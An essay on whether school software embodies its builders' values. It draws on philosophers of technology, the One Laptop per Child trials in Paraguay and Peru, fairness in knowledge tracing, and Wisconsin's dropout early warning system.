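Van de Poel has since extended the account to AI systems, which gives a partial reply. In his account, an AI system includes software, the people who use and run it, the rules they follow, programs that act and adapt on their own, and coded norms that govern those programs. People have values of their own. The designed parts, including the rules, can embody a value on the same condition as before, that they promote it because somebody designed them to.

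The school's own decisions also matter. If Dock School has a rule that any student who misses two homework assignments must serve a detention, Mr Shaw's detentions come from the rule as well as from the list. The rule embodies whatever value the school successfully designed it to promote, perhaps effort, but the list may not embody any such value.

Van de Poel also counts some users as designers. When Mr Shaw uses the list for detentions on his own, he is only departing from the company's plan. If he writes a guide to using it this way and shares it with colleagues, he has designed a new plan of use. The list can then come to embody a value of the school's that the company never intended, even though the code has not changed.

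A program that learns can lose a value without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose the company designs the list to support struggling students, but lets the program reorder the names by how often teachers open them. If teachers mostly open the records of students they mean to punish, the program will learn to put those students first. In van de Poel's terms, it has "disembodied" its original value. He recommends restricting how far such a program can adapt, or monitoring it and redesigning it when necessary.

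### What the list makes easy

Klenk's own proposal bases an object's values on its affordances, the abilities it gives people, rather than on intentions. Affordances depend on the user as well as the object, so a small child may not be able to sit on a ledge that an adult can. On Klenk's definition, an object embodies a positive value if it gives certain people, in certain conditions, an ability that there is reason to welcome, and a negative value if there is reason to oppose that ability. An AK-47 rifle makes killing easy, so it embodies a negative value even if nobody ever fires it, whatever its designer intended.

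This is the affordance account, and both teachers' uses count under it because the list makes both helping and punishing easier. A teacher's choice between them doesn't change what the list embodies, since an ability exists whether or not anyone uses it. But the list may make one easier than the other.

Some invented figures show why. Finding the five lowest names in an alphabetical register takes four minutes. Setting the detentions takes one minute, because Dock School already runs a detention room. Helping the students takes 40 minutes, because Ms Reed has to give up her lunch. The list removes the search, so it cuts the teacher's time for detentions from five minutes to one, or by 80%, but for helping only from 44 minutes to 40, or by about 9%. Hill School, which is better off, pays an assistant to run a homework room, so a teacher can send five students for help with a one-minute message.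 At Hill the list cuts the teacher's time for helping by 80% too.

The philosopher David Morrow makes a related argument, according to a post on the site of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He argues that technologies are not always neutral, because they make certain options easier or harder and so make some mistaken choices more likely. Mr Shaw may be tired and have nothing against his students, but giving a detention now takes him almost no effort.

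If an object's values don't depend on intentions, though, objects seem to embody far too many values. Van de Poel raises this objection against Klenk: a bread knife is good for stabbing, so it would have to embody killing. Klenk recognized a version of the problem himself, citing a comic film in which a murderer needs years to kill someone with a spoon. He proposes grading affordances by how many people would gain the ability, how likely they would be to succeed if they tried, and how normal the circumstances are. By these criteria, a spoon embodies almost nothing bad. The bread knife is a harder case because a person could stab someone with it in ordinary circumstances, such as in a kitchen.

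Klenk admits that "normal" probably can't be defined without bringing in values, and hopes that a tacit understanding will be enough, but for school software it may not be. If a normal school is one like Hill, with a homework room, the harm at Dock becomes a fringe case and drops out of the assessment. His definition does offer a way to avoid this, because it specifies the people and the conditions each time. An assessor can say that the list embodies one thing for teachers at Dock and another for teachers at Hill. But then nobody can describe the product's values without saying which people and conditions they mean.

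A company accused of selling a punitive product would probably blame Dock School rather than the list. Klenk answers this sort of objection by arguing that what an object lets people do depends on the object and the circumstances together, and that neither has priority. In this case, the punishment depends on both the school's detention room and the software's list of five names.

### A feature with no other justification

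Miller's own test depends less on circumstances and doesn't require knowing what the designer intended. He says an artefact embodies a value if its function carries that value, performing the function well requires certain physical features, and there is no other reasonable justification for those features. Even his example of bench bars may not clearly pass, since an armrest also helps an elderly person stand up.

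The homework list fails the test for both support and discipline, because either purpose could reasonably justify the ordering. A button that gave the first five students a detention would pass the test for discipline, because it is hard to think what else it could be for. Miller presents passing the test as sufficient but not necessary for embodying a value, so failing it doesn't show that a feature is neutral.

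His talk of physical features suits benches better than software, since one laptop can run the list and many other programs. He considers a similar objection that critics might raise about sexist video games, that the sexism is in the content and the hardware is neutral. He replies that content can't exist without some material that stores and displays it. That is true, but the sorting order would be the same on any machine, so in practice the test has to apply to the code.

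### Harm from neglect

Suppose nobody at the company considered that a student might do no homework because they have no computer. Mr Shaw's detentions then fall mainly on the poorest students in the class. On the intention account this is a side effect, and the list embodies no bias against poor students. In 2014 van de Poel and Kroes left open whether something must be designed for a value to embody it, but van de Poel later made this a requirement. He adds that when a harm keeps happening, the designers have a duty to redesign the product. Until they do, he would say that it *fails to embody* a good value, such as fairness, and not that it embodies a bad one. The distinction may seem slight to a student in detention, but it matters a good deal to the company, which could answer a charge of built-in bias by publishing its specification.

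On the affordance account, the specification doesn't determine which values the software embodies. At Dock, the list makes it easy for teachers to punish students for being poor, so it embodies that value there. Dock could change what the list embodies by opening a homework room, without any change to the code. If a budget cut eliminated Hill's assistant, the same software could go from good to bad for students there within months.

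Other writers fall in between. Heyndels thinks a technology's moral character can come from harmful functions nobody intended as well as from the intended ones. Miller describes an HP camera that, in a widely watched video, followed a white woman's face but not a Black man's. He suggests failures like this may reveal the makers' tacit judgements about their users' needs. A critic could similarly argue that the company had ranked other children's needs above those of the neglected students without admitting it. This suspicion is fair when the neglected group is large and well known, as poor students in state schools are, but it is risky as a general rule because every product neglects somebody.

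Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, note that in machine learning the question usually comes up as algorithmic bias, which can enter through the training data or the way people label it. Designers don't usually intend this bias either, so a critic who relies on the intention account would have to call most of it a side effect, or at worst a failure to embody fairness.

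### Which accounts the origin claim needs

As worded, the origin claim depends on the intention account or something close to it, because the value has to be the *builder's*. Anyone who makes the claim about a product has to show that the builder aimed at the value and that the product tends to promote it when teachers use it as planned. Miller's test may help where the documents are missing, but only with features that have a single plausible purpose.

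The affordance account lets us attribute a value to software without tracing it to anyone. That is enough for a critic who only wants to show that the list is bad for poor students at Dock, whether or not the company had any view about them. A critic who goes on to say that the company doesn't care about poor students has switched accounts and needs new evidence for that claim.

If the neutrality thesis is true, the origin claim is false as stated, but a similar claim can still be true. Gabriel and Ghazavi argue that every widely used technology changes the balance of possible outcomes and so is not neutral in that sense, wherever one thinks value ultimately resides. Pitt could accept this. He could also accept that the company's staff had values, that these values led them to choose an order for the names, and that the order changed what teachers did. An investigator can check each of those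 statements without deciding whether the software itself had values.

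## How builders' goals become features of software

The people who want a piece of school software made often don't write it themselves. A foundation or an investor pays for it, managers turn the funder's aim into a target, programmers write rules to meet the target, and the first teachers to use the product ask for changes. Any of them can change the original aim, so anyone testing whether a product's values come from its builders has to trace that aim from the funder to the finished software.

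Suppose a foundation wants poor students to catch up in maths and gives a grant to the company behind the invented homework platform. They agree to measure success by the number of skills students master each term. The platform counts a skill as mastered after three correct answers in a row, so the company now has a reason not to raise the requirement to five, which would lower the recorded total, and a reason to split long topics into many short ones, which would increase it. The grant therefore rewards shallow practice, even though nobody involved thinks poor students should get it.

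The company also needs schools to try the product. Hill School, which has the laptops and the staff for it, answers within a day. Dock School has two vacancies in its maths department and never replies. Hill's teachers ask for harder problems and a way for quick students to skip ahead, and the company adds both. Dock buys the finished product two years later. Its head of maths can set classes, topics and deadlines, but can't change what counts as mastery or the assumption that each student works alone.

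Holstein and Doroudi write that AI-based teaching systems rarely let teachers adapt them, partly because the systems' components depend on one another. They contrast these systems with ASSISTments, a simpler platform that lets teachers write or change their own assignments. Teachers who have time to do this benefit most.

### Whom the builder knows

In 2019, Meaney and Fikes named the Hill and Dock pattern "early-adopter iteration bias." As Holstein and Doroudi explain it, the teachers and students who take part in the earliest rounds of design tend to be relatively privileged, so the product comes to fit their needs. A company can produce this bias without machine learning, just by listening to a narrow sample of users.

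It is unclear how common the pattern is, and a funder can reverse it by paying for pilots in poor schools. It would also matter less if developers already knew what schools like Dock were like. Reich and Ito, whose review Holstein and Doroudi draw on, point to the "social distance between developers and those they seek to serve". In one 2013 experiment, Black American students showed more scientific reasoning when a virtual character spoke to them in African American Vernacular English than when it spoke mainstream American English. An older study found that students' performance on word problems depended on how familiar the situation was, even when the maths was the same. A developer who grew up with the mainstream dialect and the usual word problems could easily not think to test for either effect.

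Another example is the assumption that each student works alone at a screen. In some countries, students tend to gather around a computer and work together. The program then treats the group's answers as one child's and uses them to choose that child's next exercise.

Holstein and Doroudi treat all of this as one route to inequity, through the design of the whole system, including its theory of teaching and its business model. The other three routes are data, algorithms and the people who act on the output. A new program can reproduce past injustices reflected in its data. Even when the records are fair, an algorithm can serve a small group badly, because it can score well overall by fitting the majority. Two dashboards with identical estimates can have opposite effects if one prompts teachers to question a low opinion of a student and the other confirms it.

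### One Laptop per Child

The founders of One Laptop per Child stated their beliefs more openly than most builders do. Nicholas Negroponte, a co-founder of the MIT Media Lab, announced the project in 2005. He wanted to give every child in poor countries a cheap, sturdy laptop. The idea came from his colleague Seymour Papert, who had argued since the 1960s that children learn best by making things, including computer programs, a theory he called constructionism. In a 2006 lecture, Negroponte called the plan "an education project; not a laptop project" and described Papert's method as the child teaching the computer.

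Equity was part of the project from the start. Negroponte told Big Think that the group's early work in the 1970s included very poor districts. He writes in *One laptop per child* that he and Papert put Apple II computers in primary schools outside Dakar in 1982, and that the programme proved that children in remote, poor regions take to computers easily.

That does not show that children can learn without much teaching, but Negroponte claimed they could. OLPC News' *USA Educators* quotes him saying that the project was not about training teachers, building schools or writing a curriculum: "It's about leveraging the children themselves."

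Much of the project's laptop, the XO, was predictable from these statements alone. It came with programming tools and a wireless network that was meant to link nearby machines directly. Negroponte liked to throw one across a stage to show how tough it was. The project shipped only 1% extra machines as spares because it expected children to do the repairs. Papert had said that an eight-year-old could handle 90% of technical support.

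In *The Charisma Machine*, Ames (2019) says the founders of One Laptop per Child had a "technically precocious boy" in mind. She calls their method "nostalgic design" because they drew on memories of their first computers. In *Morgan Ames on the Life, Death, and Legacy*, an interview with the University of California research centre CITRIS, she notes that these memories left out the people who bought the machine and answered their questions. She adds elsewhere that most of their classmates couldn't have cared less about computers. The social distance here is unusual because the developers were designing for themselves at the age of ten.

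Money also shaped the project. According to Citizendium's *The Children's Machine*, founding corporate members such as Google, AMD and News Corp gave $2 million each. OLPC News' *One Laptop Per Child and Education Reform* explains that the project needed enormous orders to sell the laptop at a low price, and that only education ministries could place them. The project's leaders expected children to overtake their teachers, yet they had to sell through the ministries that employed those teachers.

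### Ten thousand laptops in Paraguay

Ames spent seven months studying the project in Paraguay, where a local charity, Paraguay Educa, gave out 10,000 laptops. In 2010, supporters elsewhere cited it as a great success. The charity had departed from the founders' plan by installing sockets and internet connections, training teachers and paying for ongoing support.

Even so, about two-thirds of the students hardly used their laptops. For 15% of all students this was because the machine was broken, and for about half it was because they found it dull or frustrating. The remaining third used theirs mainly for games, music and videos, for which the hardware was badly suited. Most teachers gave up planning lessons around the laptops because some students had left them at home, others had not charged them, and others had deleted the software.

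The belief that children could keep the laptops running also proved wrong. In Jenkins's *Interview with Morgan G. Ames on 'The Charisma Machine'* (2019), Ames says that just over a year after the handout, 15% of the laptops did not work and at least another 15% had faults such as missing keys. When she returned in 2013, one participant estimated that at most 40% were usable.

She also looked for children who had done what the founders hoped, and found a handful who took up programming or photography. None of them fit the founders' picture of the self-taught child, because all had encouragement from an adult in the family, usually a mother or aunt, and many already had a computer at home, which was rare in Paraguay.

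One observer's account of one project can't show what would have happened without the laptops. But the laptops disappointed even in a place where they had more support than their builders had planned.

### The trial in Peru

Peru's government bought about 900,000 XO laptops, began with schools in the poorest districts, and used a lottery to decide which of several hundred rural primary schools would get them first. Researchers could then compare the schools that won the lottery with those that lost.

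In *Technology and Child Development*, Cristia, Ibarraran and colleagues (2017) reported on 318 schools after 15 months. The number of computers per student had risen from 0.12 to 1.18 in the schools with the programme, and students used computers much more, both in school and at home. Students' scores in maths and language did not improve. There was some inconclusive evidence of a gain in general cognitive skills.

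Fifteen months may have been too short to show gains, so Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru*, followed a separate group of 531 schools from the same lottery, using records that run to 2019. On second-grade exams, they could rule out any gain larger than 0.05 standard deviations, which would move a student from the middle of the range to about the 52nd percentile. They found no effect on later test scores, finishing primary or secondary school, or entering university. The share of primary students who moved up a grade each year fell by one percentage point.

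The main reasons are how schools and families used the laptops. The programme offered teachers a 40-hour course, and teachers in laptop schools were 35 percentage points more likely to have had training, but their digital skills were no better. Classroom use rose only a little. Students used the laptops more at home and got better at using them, but their skills improved little on ordinary computers and not at all on the internet.

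The trial tested Peru's version of the idea, in which the laptops had no internet access. A later study found modest gains after Peruvian schools went online, so laptops with internet access might have done better. Control schools also received some laptops from 2011, though never one for each child.

The programme strongly supports the origin claim, since the founders' beliefs predicted both the machine and the thin arrangements for looking after it. The transfer claim mostly fails, because few children used the laptop as its builders intended. On the inequality claim, the programme had a real chance to narrow the gap between rural and urban children. In 2016, 17% of Peru's rural second-graders met the national maths standard, compared with 37% of urban ones. An earlier draft of *Laptops in the Long-Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2024) found that delays in finishing primary school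 were greater among children whose carers had little education, but the estimate of the overall delay is too uncertain to give this finding much weight. The money is a clearer loss. Each laptop cost about $200, and Peru spent roughly $460 a year on each primary student when the programme began.

Negroponte later wrote in MIT Technology Review that children "learn a great deal by themselves", and that the question was how much. In rural Peru, children seem to have learned very little schoolwork by themselves.

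### Teaching machines

Papert was partly reacting against an earlier teaching machine. In 1958 the psychologist B. F. Skinner described a box that showed a student a short statement with a word missing. The student wrote the word on a strip of paper, moved a lever to uncover the answer, and judged whether the two matched. The machine dropped questions that the student had marked as right and brought back the others. Skinner thought that immediate success strengthens behaviour, so he wanted students to move in very small steps, get most answers right and not have to wait for a teacher to mark their work. Papert objected to using computers to program children, and wanted children to write the programs themselves.

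These two builders had opposite theories and produced very different machines, which gives the origin claim some support. Later personalised learning software mostly resembles Skinner's machine. One student sits at one screen, answers short questions, learns at once whether each answer was right, and moves on after enough right answers. The newer programs also choose from thousands of questions and keep a record that the company can study. TLTLab's *Do Educational Technologies Have Politics?*, on a research project led by Paulo Blikstein, reports "striking similarities" between the language around Skinner's machine and that around products of the 2010s and 2020s. It also reports large differences between the stated aims of companies selling AI for education and what their products do.

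The resemblance doesn't prove that today's developers share Skinner's view of learning. Short questions with one right answer are also the easiest for a computer to mark, so technical limits could have produced the same design. Language models can now respond to open-ended work, so if marking was the obstacle, products should start to move away from Skinner's format. If they don't, the reason is probably their builders' view of learning.

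### How much practice is enough

Skinner let students work at their own speed, but a program's builder must also decide when a student has practised enough. The simplest method is to give everyone the amount that suits an average learner. Suppose an average student who doesn't yet know a skill has a 0.2 chance of learning it from each exercise. Her chance of still not knowing it after 14 exercises is 0.8 to the power of 14, or about 4%, so a builder who wants at least 95% of students to learn the skill would assign 14.

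| Chance of learning per exercise | Know the skill after 14 exercises | Exercises needed to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 77% | 29 |
| 0.2 | 96% | 14 |
| 0.3 | 99% | 9 |

The slower student gets about half the practice she needs, and the faster one does five unnecessary exercises. The damage grows over a course. If five skills work this way, and learning one doesn't affect the others, 97% of the fast students will know all five, but only 27% of the slow ones will. The builder caused this gap by choosing an average, without meaning to harm the slow students.

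Adaptive platforms exist largely to give each student the right amount of practice. Many use knowledge tracing, which estimates from a student's answers whether she knows a skill, so that the program can stop at the right time. The usual version, Bayesian knowledge tracing, uses four probabilities: that she knew the skill at the start, that she learns it from each exercise, that she guesses right without knowing it, and that she answers wrong despite knowing it.

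Suppose the program estimates a 50% chance that a student knows a skill, and the chances of guessing and slipping are both 0.2. She gets the next question right. Students who know the skill answer correctly 80% of the time, and those who don't, 20%, so the estimate rises to (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2), which is 80%. The program then allows for the chance that the exercise taught her the skill. With the average learning rate of 0.2, the estimate becomes 84%, but if her own rate is 0.1, it should be 82%. The error is small, but it recurs with every exercise and always makes the estimate too high for slow learners. Practice stops when the estimate passes a threshold, usually 95%.

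In *Fairer but Not Fair Enough*, Doroudi and Brunskill (2019) simulated slow learners, who had a 0.05 chance of learning per exercise, and fast learners, who had a 0.3 chance. They compared a single model fitted to both groups, a separate model for each group, and the rule that ASSISTments has used, which stops practice after three right answers in a row.

| When practice stops | Slow learners who hadn't learned | Fast learners who hadn't learned | Unneeded exercises, slow learners |
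|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 5.5% | 0.3% | 5.0 |
| A model for each group | 3.0% | 2.0% | 5.6 |
| Three right in a row | 10.3% | 0.9% | 4.4 |
| Five right in a row | 0.4% | 0.02% | 9.9 |

Requiring three correct answers in a row does worst because slow learners do many more exercises before they learn the skill, which gives them more chances of a lucky run. Requiring five nearly closes the gap, but students who have already learned the skill do about twice as much unneeded work. Still, every row of the table is a great improvement on fixed practice, which would have to set about 46 unneeded exercises per student to get the gap as small as the single model does.

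A harder problem appears if the theory of learning is wrong. Bayesian knowledge tracing assumes that a student either knows a skill or doesn't. Doroudi and Brunskill also simulated students who improve gradually. When a program using Bayesian knowledge tracing declared that they had mastered the skill, the slow learners had a 49% chance of getting the next question right and the fast learners 60%. Using a separate model for each group left the gap at 11 points, with chances of 45% and 56%. A program that assumed gradual learning and estimated each student's own rate brought both groups to about 95%.

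All of these students were simulated, and using slow learners to represent disadvantaged students is an assumption. Doroudi and Brunskill count an outcome as fair if all students end up knowing the same amount, however long it takes them, but a student who has to do twice the homework might disagree.

Real platforms adapt the amount of practice, which removes most of the problem with the 14 exercises, but the rest has been hard to fix. Corbett and Anderson, who introduced knowledge tracing, noticed in the 1990s that it gave weaker students too little practice, and adjusted it to each student's error rate. Weaker students still did worse on later tests, even when the model estimated that nearly everyone had mastered the material. Khan Academy, a large free learning site, found in 2011 that among students with ten right answers in a row, those who had taken longer to get there were more likely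 to miss the next question. These examples are old, and companies may have better rules now, but research has not made the problem a priority. *Fair Knowledge Tracing in Second Language Acquisition* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that most studies of such models for language learners concentrate on accuracy and few examine fairness.

### What funders want now

The Gates Foundation is one of the largest private funders of American education. In *The next chapter of our U.S. education work* (July 2026), Allan Golston, the outgoing head of its US programme, set targets for 2030. Schools should have tools that can support more than a year and a half of student growth. In first-year college courses that use software the foundation supports, about 80% of students should pass, and the gaps that hold back Black, Latino, Indigenous and low-income students should halve.

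The school target includes the aim of catching up but, unlike the college target, no figure for the gap. A maths program that gave poorer students 1.6 years of growth and everyone else 1.9 would meet the school target while widening the gap.

A funder's ability to measure results also affects what it pays for. Gates Foundation officials told Education Week that most of the foundation's work so far has favoured routes that include some college because there is far better data on the long-term value of college degrees than on most workplace credentials (*Gates Foundation Puts Heavier Emphasis on Career Readiness*, 2026).

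In September 2026 the Gates Foundation pledged $1 billion over two years for AI. Lake (2026), in *The Gates Foundation is spending $400 million on AI in schools*, reports that 40% will go to education in the United States and abroad, including AI tutoring. In its *Goalkeepers 2026 Report* (2026), the foundation argues that market forces alone would produce AI made by the world's richest people for their own use. This concern is close to the worry about early adopters, and the spending plan responds to it. A spokesperson told Lake that the foundation will test tools in schools with many low-income students, train their teachers, and have independent researchers evaluate the tools before it expands them. If the foundation does this, poor schools will have a say while the design can still change. Teachers Lake interviewed doubted that this would be enough and warned that the money could widen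 the divide.

In May 2026 the foundation and Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, committed $200 million over four years to health, education and economic programmes, including school tutoring. According to Quartz (2026), the foundation supplies grants, expertise and programme design, and Anthropic supplies credits for using Claude and help from its technical staff. The foundation can decide what a tutoring tool should achieve, but much of how the tool answers a child will depend on choices Anthropic made for all its users.

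### Good intentions and other people's choices

Most of the builders discussed here wanted to help poor children. Holstein and Doroudi write that the hope of narrowing gaps has often motivated work on AI in education, for instance by offering many students something like a private tutor. The simulations of adaptive practice show that this aim partly shapes the software. The claim that software reproduces its builders' values should cover helpful values too, and critics who cite it only for harmful ones are being selective.

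The people who fund and buy software also shape its design. In a 2013 post on Hack Education, the critic Audrey Watters urged readers to "follow the money", but also to examine their own politics as buyers, teachers and learners. The laptop project's founders imagined children writing programs, while Nestlé and Nickelodeon supplied popular content for the machine, as Ames told Jenkins. Peru's government chose 39 applications and about 200 e-books to load onto its laptops. In September 2026, New York City paused generative AI use for a year for nearly 600,000 students, from nursery classes to eighth grade, so a company that wants those students back will have to offer something the city can accept.

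This reply works best for large buyers. A ministry that orders 900,000 laptops can choose what is on them, and a city can make a whole industry wait. A single poor school has far less influence over the design. In Paraguay, teachers could decide little beyond whether to use the laptops in a lesson, and nearly all the teachers eventually stopped using them.

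## Grades and risk scores computed from past records

Some school software follows rules that people at a company chose, such as requiring a student to get three answers in a row right. Other software gets its rules from records of past students. A program finds which facts about those students were associated with success or failure, then applies the pattern to new students. The builder still decides which records to use, which outcome to predict and what schools should do with the prediction, but the rest comes from the past, including its inequalities.

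### How a model scores a new student

Suppose an American school district has the records of 10,000 former eighth-graders, aged about 13 at the time, and knows which of them graduated from high school on time. A new eighth-grader missed 15 days of school last year and did badly in maths. A simple program finds 400 past students with similar records, finds that 300 of them graduated on time, and gives her a score of 75.

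If the program uses many facts about each student, it finds few past students who closely match a new one, so builders use methods such as decision trees. A tree divides past students by whichever fact best separates graduates from the rest, such as whether they missed more than 12 days, and then divides each group again by another fact. The program places a new student in one of the final groups and gives her that group's graduation rate as her score. Most programs combine hundreds of trees, but the score is still roughly the graduation rate of similar past students.

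The score leaves out whatever the records leave out, such as a teacher who has taken an interest in the student. Schools also want to know who needs help, but the score predicts who won't graduate on time, which is only a proxy for that. A girl with depression and good marks, for example, will get a reassuring score.

### How income and race get in

Suppose the district deletes family income from its records. Of 1,000 students, 300 are poor. Poor families move more often, so 40% of the poor students changed schools last year, compared with 10% of the others. Half of the poor students live on the east side of town, compared with 10% of the others. If changing schools and living on the east side are unrelated within each group, both are true of 60 poor students (300 × 0.4 × 0.5) and 7 of the others (700 × 0.1 × 0.1).

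A program that groups students by these two facts creates a group that is 90% poor without using any data on income. If poor students graduated less often in the past, every student in the group gets a low score, including the seven who are better off.

Race enters the data the same way wherever neighbourhoods and schools are segregated, and it can also enter through school discipline records. In *Inside the Black Box*, a study of models that predict college success, Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues (2024) cite research showing that schools punish Black and Latino students differently from others, so a count of days suspended carries some information about race. They also cite a study in which racial gaps in predictions of college dropout persisted whether or not the model included race.

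### Three faults that people call bias

People who call such a program biased may have quite different faults in mind, and a cure for one may do nothing for another.

The records may accurately describe an unjust past. If a district underfunded a school for years and few of the school's students graduated, a low score for the next student there is a reasonable forecast. Better data would only make the forecast more exact. Whether the score helps or harms the student depends on how people use it, since it could justify extra tutoring or placement in an easier course.

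The records may also be wrong. Suppose two boys at different schools each swear at a teacher. The first boy's school suspends him for three days, while the second boy's school calls his parents. Only the first boy now has a record of bad behaviour, though both did the same thing. A builder can reduce this fault with better data, if somebody notices it.

The records behind a score may be accurate but describe other students. A girl who would get top marks at any school gets a lower score because few students at hers have done well. This doesn't matter if the district only wants to know which schools need money, but it is a serious fault if the score becomes her grade.

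### Wisconsin's early warning system

In 2011 Wisconsin's Department of Public Instruction asked for $20 million to send directly to struggling districts, according to The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm*. Governor Scott Walker cut nearly $800 million, about 7%, from two years of state school funding, including the money for those districts. In 2012 the department began piloting the Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS), hoping to narrow some of the widest graduation gaps in the country. A decade later, 94% of white students in Wisconsin graduated on time, compared with 82% of Hispanic and 71% of Black students.

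Wisconsin's dropout warning system used over 40 facts about each student. Wisconsin DPI's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* lists the previous year's attendance, days out of school for suspension or expulsion, changes of school, and state test scores in English and maths. It also mentions the student's school and "a combination of student demographic attributes", which it says ensured that students were compared with the most similar students possible. Those attributes included race, gender and family income, but The Markup found that the department's guide for schools did not mention that they were inputs.

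*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) reports that the department trained a new model every year for each grade, using the five most recent groups of students whose outcomes it knew. The model for eighth-graders in 2020–21 was therefore trained on students who had been in eighth grade between 2011 and 2016. Wisconsin gave no state tests in spring 2020 because of Covid, so the model used the 2020–21 eighth-graders' sixth-grade scores.

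Each student got a score from 0 to 100 and a margin of error, usually about 3 points. If the score plus the margin was below 78.5, the label was "high risk". About 11% of students got that label each year and 6% got "moderate". The department chose 78.5 to put a suitable number of students in each category, so the label partly reflected how many students the department thought schools could handle.

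About two-thirds of districts logged in at least once a year, especially larger ones with low graduation rates. Counsellors mainly used the labels to decide which new high school students to look at first. There was little training, and one superintendent told The Markup, "They just handed us the data." Middle schools in Racine once used the labels to choose students for a "Violence Free Zone" programme, which included sending disruptive students to a separate classroom. Students who talked to the reporters found the labels stigmatising.

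### Accurate and usually wrong

The Markup reported in 2023 that when DEWS predicted that a student would not graduate on time, it was wrong nearly three-quarters of the time. Perdomo and colleagues, using many of the same records, concluded that DEWS sorted students accurately. Among about 215,000 eighth-graders, nearly 97% of those labeled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labeled moderate-risk and fewer than 70% of those labeled high-risk.

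The two descriptions are more compatible than they seem. A student labelled high risk was about ten times as likely to miss graduation as one labelled low risk, so the ranking was informative. But most students labelled high risk still graduated. A student with a 75% chance of graduating would have been labelled high risk, and the label would have seemed wrong for the three in four such students who graduated. A teacher who took the label to mean that a child would drop out would usually have been mistaken, but the label might have been useful as a prompt to ask the child how things were going.

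The Markup also found that false alarms were more common among Black and Hispanic students. Todd Feathers reported there that the department's own 2021 analysis found the false alarm rate was 42 percentage points higher for Black students than for white students. Some gap of this kind is unavoidable in an imperfect system when one group graduates less often than another.

### Why equal accuracy gives unequal false alarms

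In a hypothetical example, 5% of the 1,000 students in one group will not graduate, compared with 20% of the 1,000 students in another. These shares are the base rates. A flag works equally well in both groups in the sense that, in each group, it identifies 60% of the students who won't graduate, and about half of the students it flags won't graduate.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
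| Will not graduate | 50 | 200 |
| Flagged, and will not graduate | 30 | 120 |
| Flagged, but will graduate | 30 | 120 |
| Will graduate | 950 | 800 |
| Future graduates flagged by mistake | 30 / 950 = 3% | 120 / 800 = 15% |

A future graduate in the second group is almost five times as likely to get a false alarm, although nobody has treated the groups differently. The second group has more true cases to catch, and the flag wrongly picks out one future graduate for each true case it catches. The second group therefore has more false alarms, spread over fewer future graduates.

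In general:

false alarm rate = share caught × (base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)) × (share of flags that are wrong ÷ share that are right)

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this relation in a 2017 paper on risk scores in criminal justice. If the share caught and the reliability of a flag are the same for both groups, the false alarm rates must differ whenever the base rates do, unless the flag never raises a false alarm.

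A school could require equal false alarm rates, but it would have to give up something else. Suppose it cuts the second group's rate to 3%, so that about 25 future graduates are flagged by mistake. To keep its flags right half the time, it could then flag only about 25 of the 200 students who won't graduate, and it would miss the other 175. If it still flagged 120 of them, its flags would be right 83% of the time in the second group and 50% of the time in the first, so a flagged student's chance of not graduating would depend on their group.

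These definitions of fairness conflict mathematically, but not every gap can be excused this way, since a system can easily be more unequal than its base rates require. Which definition a school should prefer depends on what happens after a student is flagged. If the flag leads to tutoring, missing a student who needs help is worse than a false alarm, but the reverse is true if it leads to a separate classroom.

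Perdomo and colleagues found that Wisconsin's DEWS scores were too pessimistic for all students, but more so for white students. Among students whose actual chance of graduating on time was 80%, white students scored about 35 and non-white students about 60. A school that worked up from the lowest score would reach the white students first, although all of them were equally at risk. So the system could flag too many Black students who were going to graduate and still give non-white students lower priority than white students with the same need. Perdomo and colleagues could not tell whether it had widened the gaps in graduation.

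### Whether the warning helped

Perdomo and colleagues also tested whether the high-risk label helped students. They compared students just below the cut-off with students just above it, who were alike in almost every other way. Any sudden difference in their graduation rates would probably come from the label and how schools responded to it.

The high-risk label raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points. That would be a large effect, about the difference between a school in the 35th percentile for graduation and one in the 85th. But only 1,888 students were close enough to the cut-off to be included in the estimate, and the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 2 points to a rise of nearly 12. The evidence suggested a benefit but was too weak to confirm one, so The Markup, which saw the findings before publication, went too far in reporting that DEWS had no effect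 on students it labelled high risk.

Other early warning systems have mixed results. Perdomo and colleagues cite a US Department of Education trial in 73 schools, in which using one for a year slightly reduced chronic absence but had no effect on suspensions or low marks. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports a better outcome at Georgia State University, where an advising programme that used student data raised graduation by 7 points in a six-year randomised trial. The advising itself may well explain much of that gain. A prediction can only help if somebody has the time and money to act on it, and Wisconsin had cut the money before it made its predictions.

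### Whether Wisconsin needed a score for each student

To find out what the individual scores added, Perdomo and colleagues trained two models on the same students. One used all the data, including each student's own attendance and test scores. The other used only facts about schools and districts, such as size, spending and average income, so it gave every student in the same year group at a school the same score. Among the 11% of students each model rated most at risk, 61% of those picked by the full model graduated on time, compared with 68% of those picked by the school-level model.

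The models' results were so close because Wisconsin's schools are so segregated. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of its dropouts. At those five schools, over two-thirds of students are Black or Hispanic and over 90% qualify for free or reduced-price lunches. Once the researchers knew which school a student attended, her own record added only a little to their predictions.

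Perdomo and colleagues argue that the small difference doesn't matter for helping students, because an intervention that adds five points to a student's chance of graduating does so whether she started at 61% or 68%. Their argument holds only if help works about equally well for all struggling students. In a test group of 40,000 students, the full model's list would contain roughly 300 more students who missed graduation than the school-level list, about a fifth more. If help worked only for the students in the most trouble, the individual scores would be worth having. But students on the school-level list had better attendance and test scores, so they may have been easier to help.

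The school-level model would also miss struggling students in successful districts. Perdomo and colleagues accept this but say those schools have more staff per struggling student. They warn against applying the result to places unlike Wisconsin, such as New York City. Still, a list of schools is easy to make and points towards measures like smaller classes, which nobody can give to one student at a time.

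### The system's end

When asked whether DEWS was racist, a department spokesperson told The Markup that it was not: "It's math that reflects our systems." This defends the scores as an accurate record of an unjust past, and that description was partly right. But the statement did not address the unequal errors or explain why the guide left out race.

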